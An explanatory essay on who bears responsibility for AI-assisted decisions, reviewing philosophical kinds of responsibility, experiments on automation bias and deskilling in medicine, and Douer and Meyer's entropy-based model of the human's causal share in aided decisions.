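# Human responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, and argumentation between people and machines

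## Machine-aided decisions and the kinds of responsibility

An aided decision is one that a person makes after receiving a classification, score, recommendation or argument from a machine, called the decision aid. Doctors, judges, loan officers and recruiters all make such decisions. Because the person has the final say, the person seems to be the one who must answer for the result. But the aid may draw on more information than the person has, and its output may largely determine the decision, so philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers ask whether this is fair. Computer scientists who study argumentation work on how to set out the reasons for and against an option so that people and machines can inspect and dispute them. Their work is relevant to responsibility because a person who must answer for a decision needs to be able to give reasons for it.

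In a hypothetical case, a physician sees a 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form and lead to a stroke. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely, and the man had a bleeding stomach ulcer the year before. The clinic's software processes his record and recommends the drug, but the physician decides whether to prescribe it.

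### Aided and automated decisions

Nothing reaches the pharmacy until the physician approves it. A person whose approval is needed before a decision takes effect is called a human in the loop. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this role with that of a human on the loop, a supervisor who learns of the machine's decisions before they take effect and can step in. They argue that in a fully automated process, nobody made the particular decision or could influence it directly. At most, someone is indirectly responsible, for instance for designing or buying a faulty system.

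A single task can move from one arrangement towards the other. In 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it handles only medications that a licensed provider has already prescribed. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 retrospectively. The renewal is therefore an aided decision for the first group, while for the second the physician can only correct what has already happened. In the first five months, when doctors were still in the loop, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations,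 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own, so the agreement rate is weak evidence that the review could safely end. The scheme has still grown, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Clinicians are reluctant to give up the final say. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 prescribers in the United States. Support for AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was at or below 5% for every category of new prescription, and reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. The team recruited through institutional email lists, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole profession, but opposition to new prescriptions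 was above 83%, so the sampling bias would have to be large to reverse the result.

### The forms of advice

The software in the physician's clinic could have helped her in several ways. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses a scheme that divides any such task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A machine can take over all or part of each stage, and the common forms of advice differ in how far through the stages they go.

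An alarm signals that some condition holds. For example, a warning appears if the physician starts to order the anticoagulant and the record contains a drug that interacts with it. The alarm covers part of the analysis and leaves her to decide how to respond. A score covers more of the analysis, such as the man's chance of a stroke in the next year, but she still has to decide how high a chance justifies the drug. A recommendation ("prescribe") also covers the decision stage, since someone or something has already weighed stroke against bleeding. The last form is evidence for and against each option, which the machine gathers and sorts for the physician to weigh. In this case, the man's heartbeat is a reason to prescribe the drug and his ulcer is a reason not to.

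Real products mix these forms. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes *Decision2Care*, a system that records the evidence available at each stage and assigns a probability to each option in a fixed set. The clinician can approve, modify or reject the order it proposes. LaRocco and colleagues think the right form depends on why the machine is uncertain. When the medical evidence favours two treatments about equally, they would show the clinician a summary of the competing options. When the model's training data include too few similar patients, they would show no recommendation, because a clinician may defer to one that has no sound basis.

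### Role, causal, legal and moral responsibility

"The physician is responsible for the prescription" can mean at least four things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the distinctions that most later writers use, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to machines.

*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position. The physician's duties include checking the record, explaining the risks to her patient and reviewing what the software recommends. Porter and colleagues add that, for a role to be reasonable, its duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If a clinic gave the physician only twenty seconds to review each recommendation, that duty would not be achievable.

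*Causal responsibility* concerns the effect of a person's contribution. Porter and colleagues set a threshold for it, under which someone is causally responsible if she was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The physician's signature meets this threshold because the recommendation, the pharmacy and the patient's willingness would not have produced a prescription without it. But it would also meet the threshold if she signed everything put in front of her. For aided decisions, it is more informative to ask how far her own contribution determined the decision or its outcome. This is a matter of degree, and it is the sense of causal responsibility that Douer and Meyer try to measure.

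*Legal responsibility*, or liability, is the duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In the common law, it is usually based on negligence, which requires that the physician owed the patient a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that sort of harm. *Moral responsibility* is what makes it appropriate to ask a person to justify what she did, or to praise or blame her for it. According to Porter and colleagues, a decision aid can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

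Small changes to the story pull the four apart:

- *Role without causal.* The clinic puts the physician in charge of checking renewals, but the software sends each one before it reaches her screen. She has the duty and no effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer describe a close relative of this, the "double bind" in which an operator has a role without the authority to carry it out.
- *Causal without moral.* She prescribes the drug with care and the man has an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. She caused it and has done nothing wrong. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) applies the same comparison to an AI system that behaves in an unexpected way, and concludes that surprise alone leaves no special hole in our ways of assigning responsibility.
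- *Legal without moral.* She owns the practice, and while she is abroad a doctor she employs prescribes negligently. Under vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer in law for an employee's wrongs, she may have to pay although both the causing and the fault were someone else's.
- *Moral without legal.* She approves the drug without opening the record because she wants to go home, and the man does well on it. No harm means no claim in negligence, but her patient would have every right to be angry if he found out.

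### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Some philosophers divide moral responsibility further. Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in the 1990s, and David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued for answerability as a third kind. A decision is attributable to the physician when it expresses her own judgement and values. She is answerable for it when others can fairly ask for her reasons. She is accountable for it when others can fairly blame, praise or sanction her.

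Shoemaker argues that attributability can occur on its own, partly by pointing to emotional commitments that persist against a person's better judgement, such as a mother's care for a son she knows to be a serial killer. Similarly, a physician devoted to a patient of thirty years might spare him a drug he dreads, even though she believes he ought to take it. Anyone who knows her would see the choice as characteristic of her, but she could not give a justification for it that she herself accepts.

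The reverse is more familiar in hospitals. A clinic's rules require the physician to follow the software unless she can document a reason the rules recognise. She would rather wait than prescribe, but she finds no such reason and signs the prescription. It reflects the clinic's priorities, but the patient can still fairly ask her why she signed it, and she can answer.

She can also be answerable without being accountable. Suppose the recommendation rested on a laboratory value from another patient's file, and nothing on the screen showed the mix-up. It is fair to ask for her reasons, but because they turn out to be good, she should not be blamed. Baum and colleagues accept that such an explanation gives a wronged person something, but they think it falls short in cases of discrimination, where the victim should also be able to resent someone and demand an apology.

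Cases of accountability without the other kinds of responsibility are the hardest to find. The best candidate is a lapse, as when the physician meant to check the man's kidney function and forgot. She had no reason for forgetting, and it runs against her values, but blame still seems fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a similar example of a babysitter who forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and feeds the child something it is allergic to.

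Porter and colleagues would not accept that description, because they hold that accountability always presupposes attributability. Part of the difference is over words, since they call an act attributable if the person did it voluntarily and could have foreseen the consequences, whether or not it expressed her values. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that reuses his title, goes much further and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Accountability, for Smith, is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. Smith thinks even unintended omissions generally reflect what a person takes to matter, so the forgetful physician is answerable after all. The devoted physician is answerable too, because thirty years of shared history are themselves a reason she could cite. Smith admits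 to seeing no rational way to settle the disagreement about such emotional cases.

The three labels are worth keeping for machine-aided decisions on either view. If a physician receives a recommendation without the reasons for it, she may have little to say when her patient asks why, but the hospital can still discipline her.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act if and only if she had enough control over it and knew, in the relevant respects, what she was doing.

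Harry Frankfurt's examples challenge one natural reading of control, that the person could have done otherwise. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out, Black wants Jones to perform some action and could make him do it, but never has to because Jones does it for his own reasons. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that control lies in the process that actually produced the act. That process must be the person's own, and it must respond to reasons, meaning that it would have led to a different act in at least some cases where there was good reason for one. On their account, a working "reject" button does not settle whether the physician had control over her decision. She did if a new bleed in the record would have made her stop. If she approves every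 recommendation whatever the record contains, her claim to control over this one is weak, though she may well be to blame for letting the habit form.

The knowledge condition has up to four parts. The physician should be aware of what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to her. The first part is harder to meet than it seems, because one act can be described in many ways. Baum and colleagues imagine a manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black woman's job application on the advice of an accredited system that he does not know is biased. Herbert knows that he is rejecting an application but not that he is discriminating, so they argue that he is responsible for the act only under the first description. Similarly, the physician with the misfiled laboratory value knows that she is prescribing an anticoagulant but cannot know that she is basing the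 prescription on another patient's results.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. If the physician skipped the training that covered misfiled results, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that choice. They disagree about how much awareness the condition requires. Some require a conscious thought at the moment of acting, while others accept background beliefs, objecting that the stricter standard would let people escape blame by not thinking. Writers on AI mostly need the weaker standard, under which it is enough that the physician was in a position to know. When nobody involved meets both conditions but someone ought to be responsible for the harm, philosophers call the situation a responsibility gap.

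### Arguments and practical reasoning

An argument is a claim and the reasons someone offers for accepting it. "He should have the drug, because his heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke" is an argument. "He bled last year" becomes part of an argument when someone uses it to object to the drug, and "the ulcer has healed" becomes part of one when someone uses it to answer that objection. People can dispute an argument by denying a reason, or by accepting the reason but denying that it supports the claim.

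Baum and colleagues distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A motivating reason is the consideration a person relied on, which may be false. Their example is someone who eats spinach in the mistaken belief that it is a good source of iron. Similarly, if the physician prescribes because she believes the ulcer has healed, and it has not, her motivating reason is false and so is not a normative reason. They extend motivating reasons to machines in a reduced sense, as the information that actually played a part in producing the output, without assuming that the machine is aware of anything.

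Practical reasoning ends in a decision about what to do, while theoretical reasoning ends in a belief about how things are. A stroke score belongs to theoretical reasoning because its conclusion is an estimate of the man's risk, which later events can support or count against. "Prescribe the drug" is a practical conclusion, and it doesn't follow from any facts about his heart or stomach without a goal and a view of what matters more. The physician and her patient might agree on every figure and still disagree about the prescription, because she most wants to prevent a stroke and he most wants to avoid another bleed.

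## How a machine's advice changes what people decide

Suppose the clinic's software recommends the anticoagulant because it has missed a second bleed in the man's record. If the physician signs, she over-relies on the software, meaning that she follows a decision aid when it is wrong. If the recommendation is sound and she rejects it, she under-relies on it. Researchers usually measure over-reliance by planting wrong recommendations and counting how often people agree with them. When the answer is a number, they can also calculate the weight of advice:

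weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

If the physician first estimates the man's yearly risk of a stroke at 4%, the software estimates it at 8%, and she settles on 7%, the weight is 3/4. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the software's estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted it. The weight measures only how far she moved. Whether she was right to move depends on which estimate was closer to the truth.

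Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information, including one's own judgement. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. In one of these, Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, some with an automated diagnosis. Incorrect diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from about 85% to 42%, and that of the other physicians from 86% to 27%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved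 without help.

### What the person sees first

Many decision aids show their recommendation as soon as the user opens the case. A physician using one reads the record already knowing what the software proposes, and may look mainly for facts that fit. Psychologists call the influence of early information on later judgement the anchoring effect. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw a suggestion before forming their own judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in medical diagnosis, but showing the advice first also raised overall accuracy. Delaying the advice can therefore reduce accuracy when the aid is usually right.

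The best-known figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

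| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were more likely than experienced ones to accept a category that was too high, but errors of omission were about as common in every group.

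The ten correct suggestions at the start probably mattered. Nourani and colleagues (2022) showed people either an intelligent system's strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. Experts revised their first impression over time more than novices did.

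### Forming a view of one's own

One remedy is to have the physician decide before the recommendation appears. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three: deciding first and then updating, waiting for the advice, and having to request it. They compared these with ordinary displays that gave the recommendation along with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. The two kinds of design did about equally well when the AI was right, but the forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance when it was wrong. However, participants trusted and preferred the ordinary displays, which took less effort. A clinic that chose software based on its doctors' preferences might therefore pick a design that led them to accept more wrong advice.

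Deciding first brings a risk of under-reliance on the AI. In the experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, people who had already made an assessment tended to stick to it when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed, they became more inclined to trust it in later cases. In both situations, people anchored on their own first answer. If the physician has already written "wait" in the record, for example, she has a reason to defend that decision when the AI disagrees.

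She also needs the skill to form a sound view of her own, and using the aid may erode that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for detecting growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software before and after its introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before to 22.4% of 648 after, according to the ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

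The size of the drop is uncertain; HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69). This was an observational comparison of two periods, so some other change at the centres could have contributed. However, the investigators told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that they saw the drop in several centres and in most endoscopists. "Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because the second period covered only about three months, which seems short for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to looking less hard. Either way, a doctor in this position is a weaker check on the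 software than her experience would suggest.

Trainees who work with a machine's advice may never develop the skill to decide without it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work on office tasks in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. A junior doctor who has always seen the machine's recommendation first might not notice that she cannot decide without it.

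### Weighing the advice

Ideally, the physician should weigh her own view and the software's by how reliable each is for this kind of case. People seldom know this, so they go by their general trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves, which are both poor guides. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but still followed it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced. A short introductory course might therefore move staff from rejecting AI advice to over-relying on it. Knowledge of the task is more dependable than knowledge of AI. Among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, Kücking and colleagues (2024)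 found that those with better diagnostic skill and specific training in wound care agreed less often with false recommendations.

People also give a machine's advice more weight when they like its answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants algorithmic scores for teachers and asked whether to end their contracts. Participants were more inclined to dismiss a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch teacher with a similar score. The researchers call this selective adherence, and they found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found none in their experiments and considered confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits an existing belief, the stronger influence. A more accurate aid would largely solve automation bias. Selective adherence is harder to deal with, because a prejudiced official can follow the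 machine when it supports the prejudice and overrule it when it does not, adding discrimination that was not in the scores.

People who rely too little on a good aid can lose most of its benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts.

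That result was consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Later trials have had more varied results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a subsequent trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or the model is built into a collaborative workflow. The 2024 average is therefore a poor predictor of results in any particular clinic.

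Over-reliance in an experiment with planted errors does not show that doctors copy machines in daily practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than chance. If the doctors had copied the chatbot wholesale, the classifier would probably have done better. But the test would not detect a few changed decisions, which could still matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

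### Time and standing to refuse

The physician may suspect that the recommendation is wrong and still approve it, because approving takes one click and refusing takes ten minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

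Findings on time pressure conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they depended on it less. An experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) suggests one reason, which is that the effect depends on whether people are short of time before or after they see the AI's suggestion. The experiment limited each period separately. People trusted their own judgement more when they had longer beforehand, and the suggestion influenced them more when they had less time afterwards. In tasks that needed more reasoning, people resisted the suggestion even when hurried. A clinic that wants independent judgement should therefore give staff enough time both before and after the recommendation appears.

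Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied people who used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Thorough checking of the recommendations improved decisions, and telling people about the errors the AI might make led them to check more. Emphasising their responsibility, as employers often do in response to careless approval, had no significant effect on how much they checked. This is only one experiment, but it counts against the idea that people will exercise responsibility simply because it has been assigned to them.

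Standing is harder to study in a laboratory, where a participant who rejects the advice has no manager to face. In a real clinic, the rules may require physicians to justify refusals in writing, but not approvals. If the physician refuses and the man has a stroke, she will be on record as having overridden a correct recommendation, whereas if she approves and he bleeds, she will be on record as having followed the system. Even a physician with no bias towards machines could decide that agreeing is safer for her.

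### Why explanations often fail to help

In the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explanations of a system's recommendations often made the system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations strengthened unwarranted trust. People can take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence, even when the reasons are bad. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations added to people's mental load, which left them less able to evaluate the advice. Simplifying explanations doesn't reliably solve this, because in a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) explanations with little information made people the most vulnerable to wrong recommendations.

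An explanation can also draw attention away from an AI's error. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI's output. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest of the image.

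Whether an explanation helps seems to depend mostly on whether it makes checking the advice easier than redoing the whole task. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's output was easy compared with solving the problem alone. Suppose the software explains its recommendation with "no bleeding since the ulcer healed" and links to the relevant entries. The physician can open them and find the second bleed within a minute. If it lists only the weights that a model gave to age, blood pressure and forty other variables, she can't tell whether the conclusion is right without assessing the man from scratch, which she could have done without the explanation.

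### When deferring is reasonable

Much of this research treats agreement with a wrong recommendation as a failure of the person. That fairly describes the single case, but it doesn't show that the person's policy was bad. Someone who always follows an aid that is right 99 times in 100 will over-rely on it once in those 100 cases, and may still do better than someone who tries to catch the error.

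Machines have now reached the point where this matters for difficult medical judgements. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported on a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency cases. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model to act as a panel of clinical experts. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. The benchmark included 304 unusually hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes'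 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% |

Such a gap leaves a physician little room to overrule the machine, as a rough calculation shows. Take 100 complex cases, with the physician right 36% of the time and the machine 83%, and assume that their errors are independent. Only the machine would be right in about 53 cases (0.83 × 0.64 × 100), and only the physician in about 6 (0.17 × 0.36 × 100). If she used her own diagnosis whenever they differed, she would correct 6 errors and introduce 53. She could do better than always deferring to the machine if she overruled it selectively. But even if she caught all 6 errors, she would do worse once she wrongly overruled more than 6 of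 the 53 correct diagnoses, or about one in nine. If both tend to err on the same cases, she has even less room.

These figures support deferring to the machine on a diagnosis when the case resembles those in the benchmark and the doctor is a generalist working alone. The comparison did not include specialist teams, and simulated cases cannot show whether patients would fare better. The doctor may also have information that the machine was not given, such as that the patient is not taking his tablets. Even a correct diagnosis does not determine which treatment the patient would prefer.

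Some of the behaviour that experiments count as automation bias looks reasonable in this light. In the mammogram study, an aid with the later error rate of 12 in 40 would have had less than a 3% chance of getting the first ten cases right. Radiologists who took those ten as a fair sample therefore had good reason to think the aid was more accurate than it was. Their mistake was to give its early record more weight than the images in front of them, which is easier to excuse the less experienced they were.

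Deference is a fault when the person ignores specific evidence of an error, or has no good evidence that the aid is reliable for this kind of case. It can also be a fault when others are counting on her for an independent check. Suppose the hospital assumes that she will catch the software's mistakes, but she approves whatever it recommends. Her patients may get better diagnoses than her own judgement would give them, but the hospital is wrong about how well it is protected. She should tell the hospital what she is doing, so that it can either give her the time and information to check or look for errors in some other way.

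## Calculating the human's share in an aided decision

If the physician approves whatever the software recommends, she signs every prescription, but her judgement changes none of them. Douer and Meyer built their responsibility quantification model, ResQu, to calculate the human's share of an aided decision on a scale from 0 to 1. They intend it to measure only causal responsibility.

### Entropy and the share

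The model relies on entropy, which in information theory measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will nearly always be right. For an outcome X whose possible values have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone has learned Y. If X is the human's choice and Y is the machine's classification, then

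share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The share is 0 if the machine's output settles what the person will do, and 1 if it gives no clue.

Suppose the software recommends the anticoagulant for half of the patients, and the physician follows it 90% of the time, whether it recommends for or against the drug. An observer who cannot see the software's output has 1 bit of uncertainty about each of her decisions. An observer who can see it has 0.47 bits, because there is still a 10% chance that she will overrule it. Her share is therefore about 47%. If she follows the software 99% of the time, her share is about 8%.

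She overruled the software in only 10% of cases, but the figure is 47% because nobody could tell in advance which cases she would overrule, so every case was somewhat uncertain. The 47% does not mean that she made that share of the decisions alone.

The full definition accounts for everything the machine did, including what information it gathered and how it analysed it. This matters if the software also chooses which parts of the record the physician sees. In the extreme case, an operator in an isolated room presses a button to authorise a weapon whenever a light comes on. The operator's share is then zero, even though there is a human in the loop.

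### Predicting the share from skill

To predict the human's share before anyone uses an aid, Douer and Meyer need to know how good the person and the machine are at the task. They measure this with detection sensitivity (d′), from signal detection theory. For example, patients who will bleed may tend to score higher on a blood test than patients who will not, though the two groups overlap. The test's sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A test with a sensitivity of zero is useless. If the threshold is midway between the averages, a test with a sensitivity of 1 classifies about 69% of each group correctly, and a test with a sensitivity of 2.3 classifies about 87% correctly.

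Where the threshold should be depends on how common bleeding is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, not on sensitivity. A rational person with an aid uses two thresholds. She needs less evidence of her own to say "bleed" when the aid indicates a bleed, and more when it indicates none. The more she trusts the aid, the further apart she sets the thresholds.

For someone who uses the aid perfectly and knows exactly how accurate it is, the predicted share falls as the aid improves and rises as the person improves. In Douer and Meyer's main example, the share is below 20% once the aid's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and close to zero when it is triple. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 60–80% if both are poor and 40–60% if both are good. It is higher when both are poor because a poor aid isn't worth much attention.

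The model assigns the same share to a person who must approve each decision and to one who can only step in to stop it, because it leaves out time and effort. In practice, the two shares would probably differ, since participants in the experiment corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting took more work.

### Two experiments with a sorting task

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how the aid had classified the item. Four items in ten were defective. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an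 intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that their own sensitivity was 1, and for the rest it was 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with a weak aid (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (2.3), and the first 50 with each were mainly for learning. The researchers then applied the formula to what the students had done.

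| Student's sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The large discrepancy occurs when weak judges use a strong aid. They should have overruled it on only one or two items in a hundred, but the thresholds they used imply that they overruled it on about ten. The physician overruled the software at that same rate to reach her 47%.

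Their extra contribution made the results worse. Together, these students and the strong aid performed like a single judge with a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3. They got roughly 84% of items right instead of 87%, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. The students noticed that the strong aid was better than the weak one, but they overestimated their own ability relative to it and set their two thresholds about half as far apart as they should have. A hospital that tried to raise its doctors' shares as an end in itself could also make its results worse.

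The second experiment tested a less obvious prediction, that a weak judge should contribute a lot even with a strong aid if the aid's designers weighed the errors differently from her. Thirty students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two aids with a sensitivity of 2.3. For the aid whose threshold suited the students' payoffs, the predicted share was again 12% and the measured share was 43%, so these students were overconfident too. The other aid was extremely cautious. It caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. For this aid, the predicted share was 73% and the measured share was 85%.

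The cautious aid left more to the students because its red signal was right only 51% of the time and appeared on about four items in five. On those items they had to rely mostly on their own eyes. Its green signal was right 99% of the time, but the students didn't trust it enough and rejected some items that they should have accepted without a second look. (The preprint's expanded formula subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y). The predictions seem unaffected, since the correct formula gives 73% here and the misprinted one would give about 48%.)

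The physician could be in the same position. If the software's designers feared strokes far more than bleeds, they might set it to recommend the anticoagulant to nearly everyone. She would then learn little from its recommendation and would have to make most of the decision herself, however good the software's underlying analysis was.

### How people rate their own contribution

After using each aid, the students rated on a seven-point scale how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. The weak judges rated their own contribution at 2.5 with the strong aid and 4.3 with the weak one. The skilled judges rated theirs at 3.9 with the strong aid and 4.9 with the weak one. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. This correlation is based on only six averages, and it shows only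 that the ratings and shares rise and fall together. A student with a share of 46% could still have guessed a number far from it.

The ratings depended most on how good the students thought the aid was, and less on what they had actually contributed. A physician who overestimates the software may therefore underestimate her own part in the decisions.

The students also rated whether another person using the same aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of ratings and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because rescaling removes any difference in the overall level of the ratings, and only the question about other people used the word "responsible". The experiment therefore cannot show whether people hold others to a stricter standard. It also gave students immediate feedback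 on every item, whereas a physician may never find out which of her decisions were wrong.

### A share of zero in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. About one alert in 3,900 is false, and cleaning the tank then pours detergent into the milk. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator's memory contradicts an alert, the tank is empty in 99.8% of cases. Checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production, and ruining a tank of milk costs about 5,000 on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who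 follows it has a share of zero.

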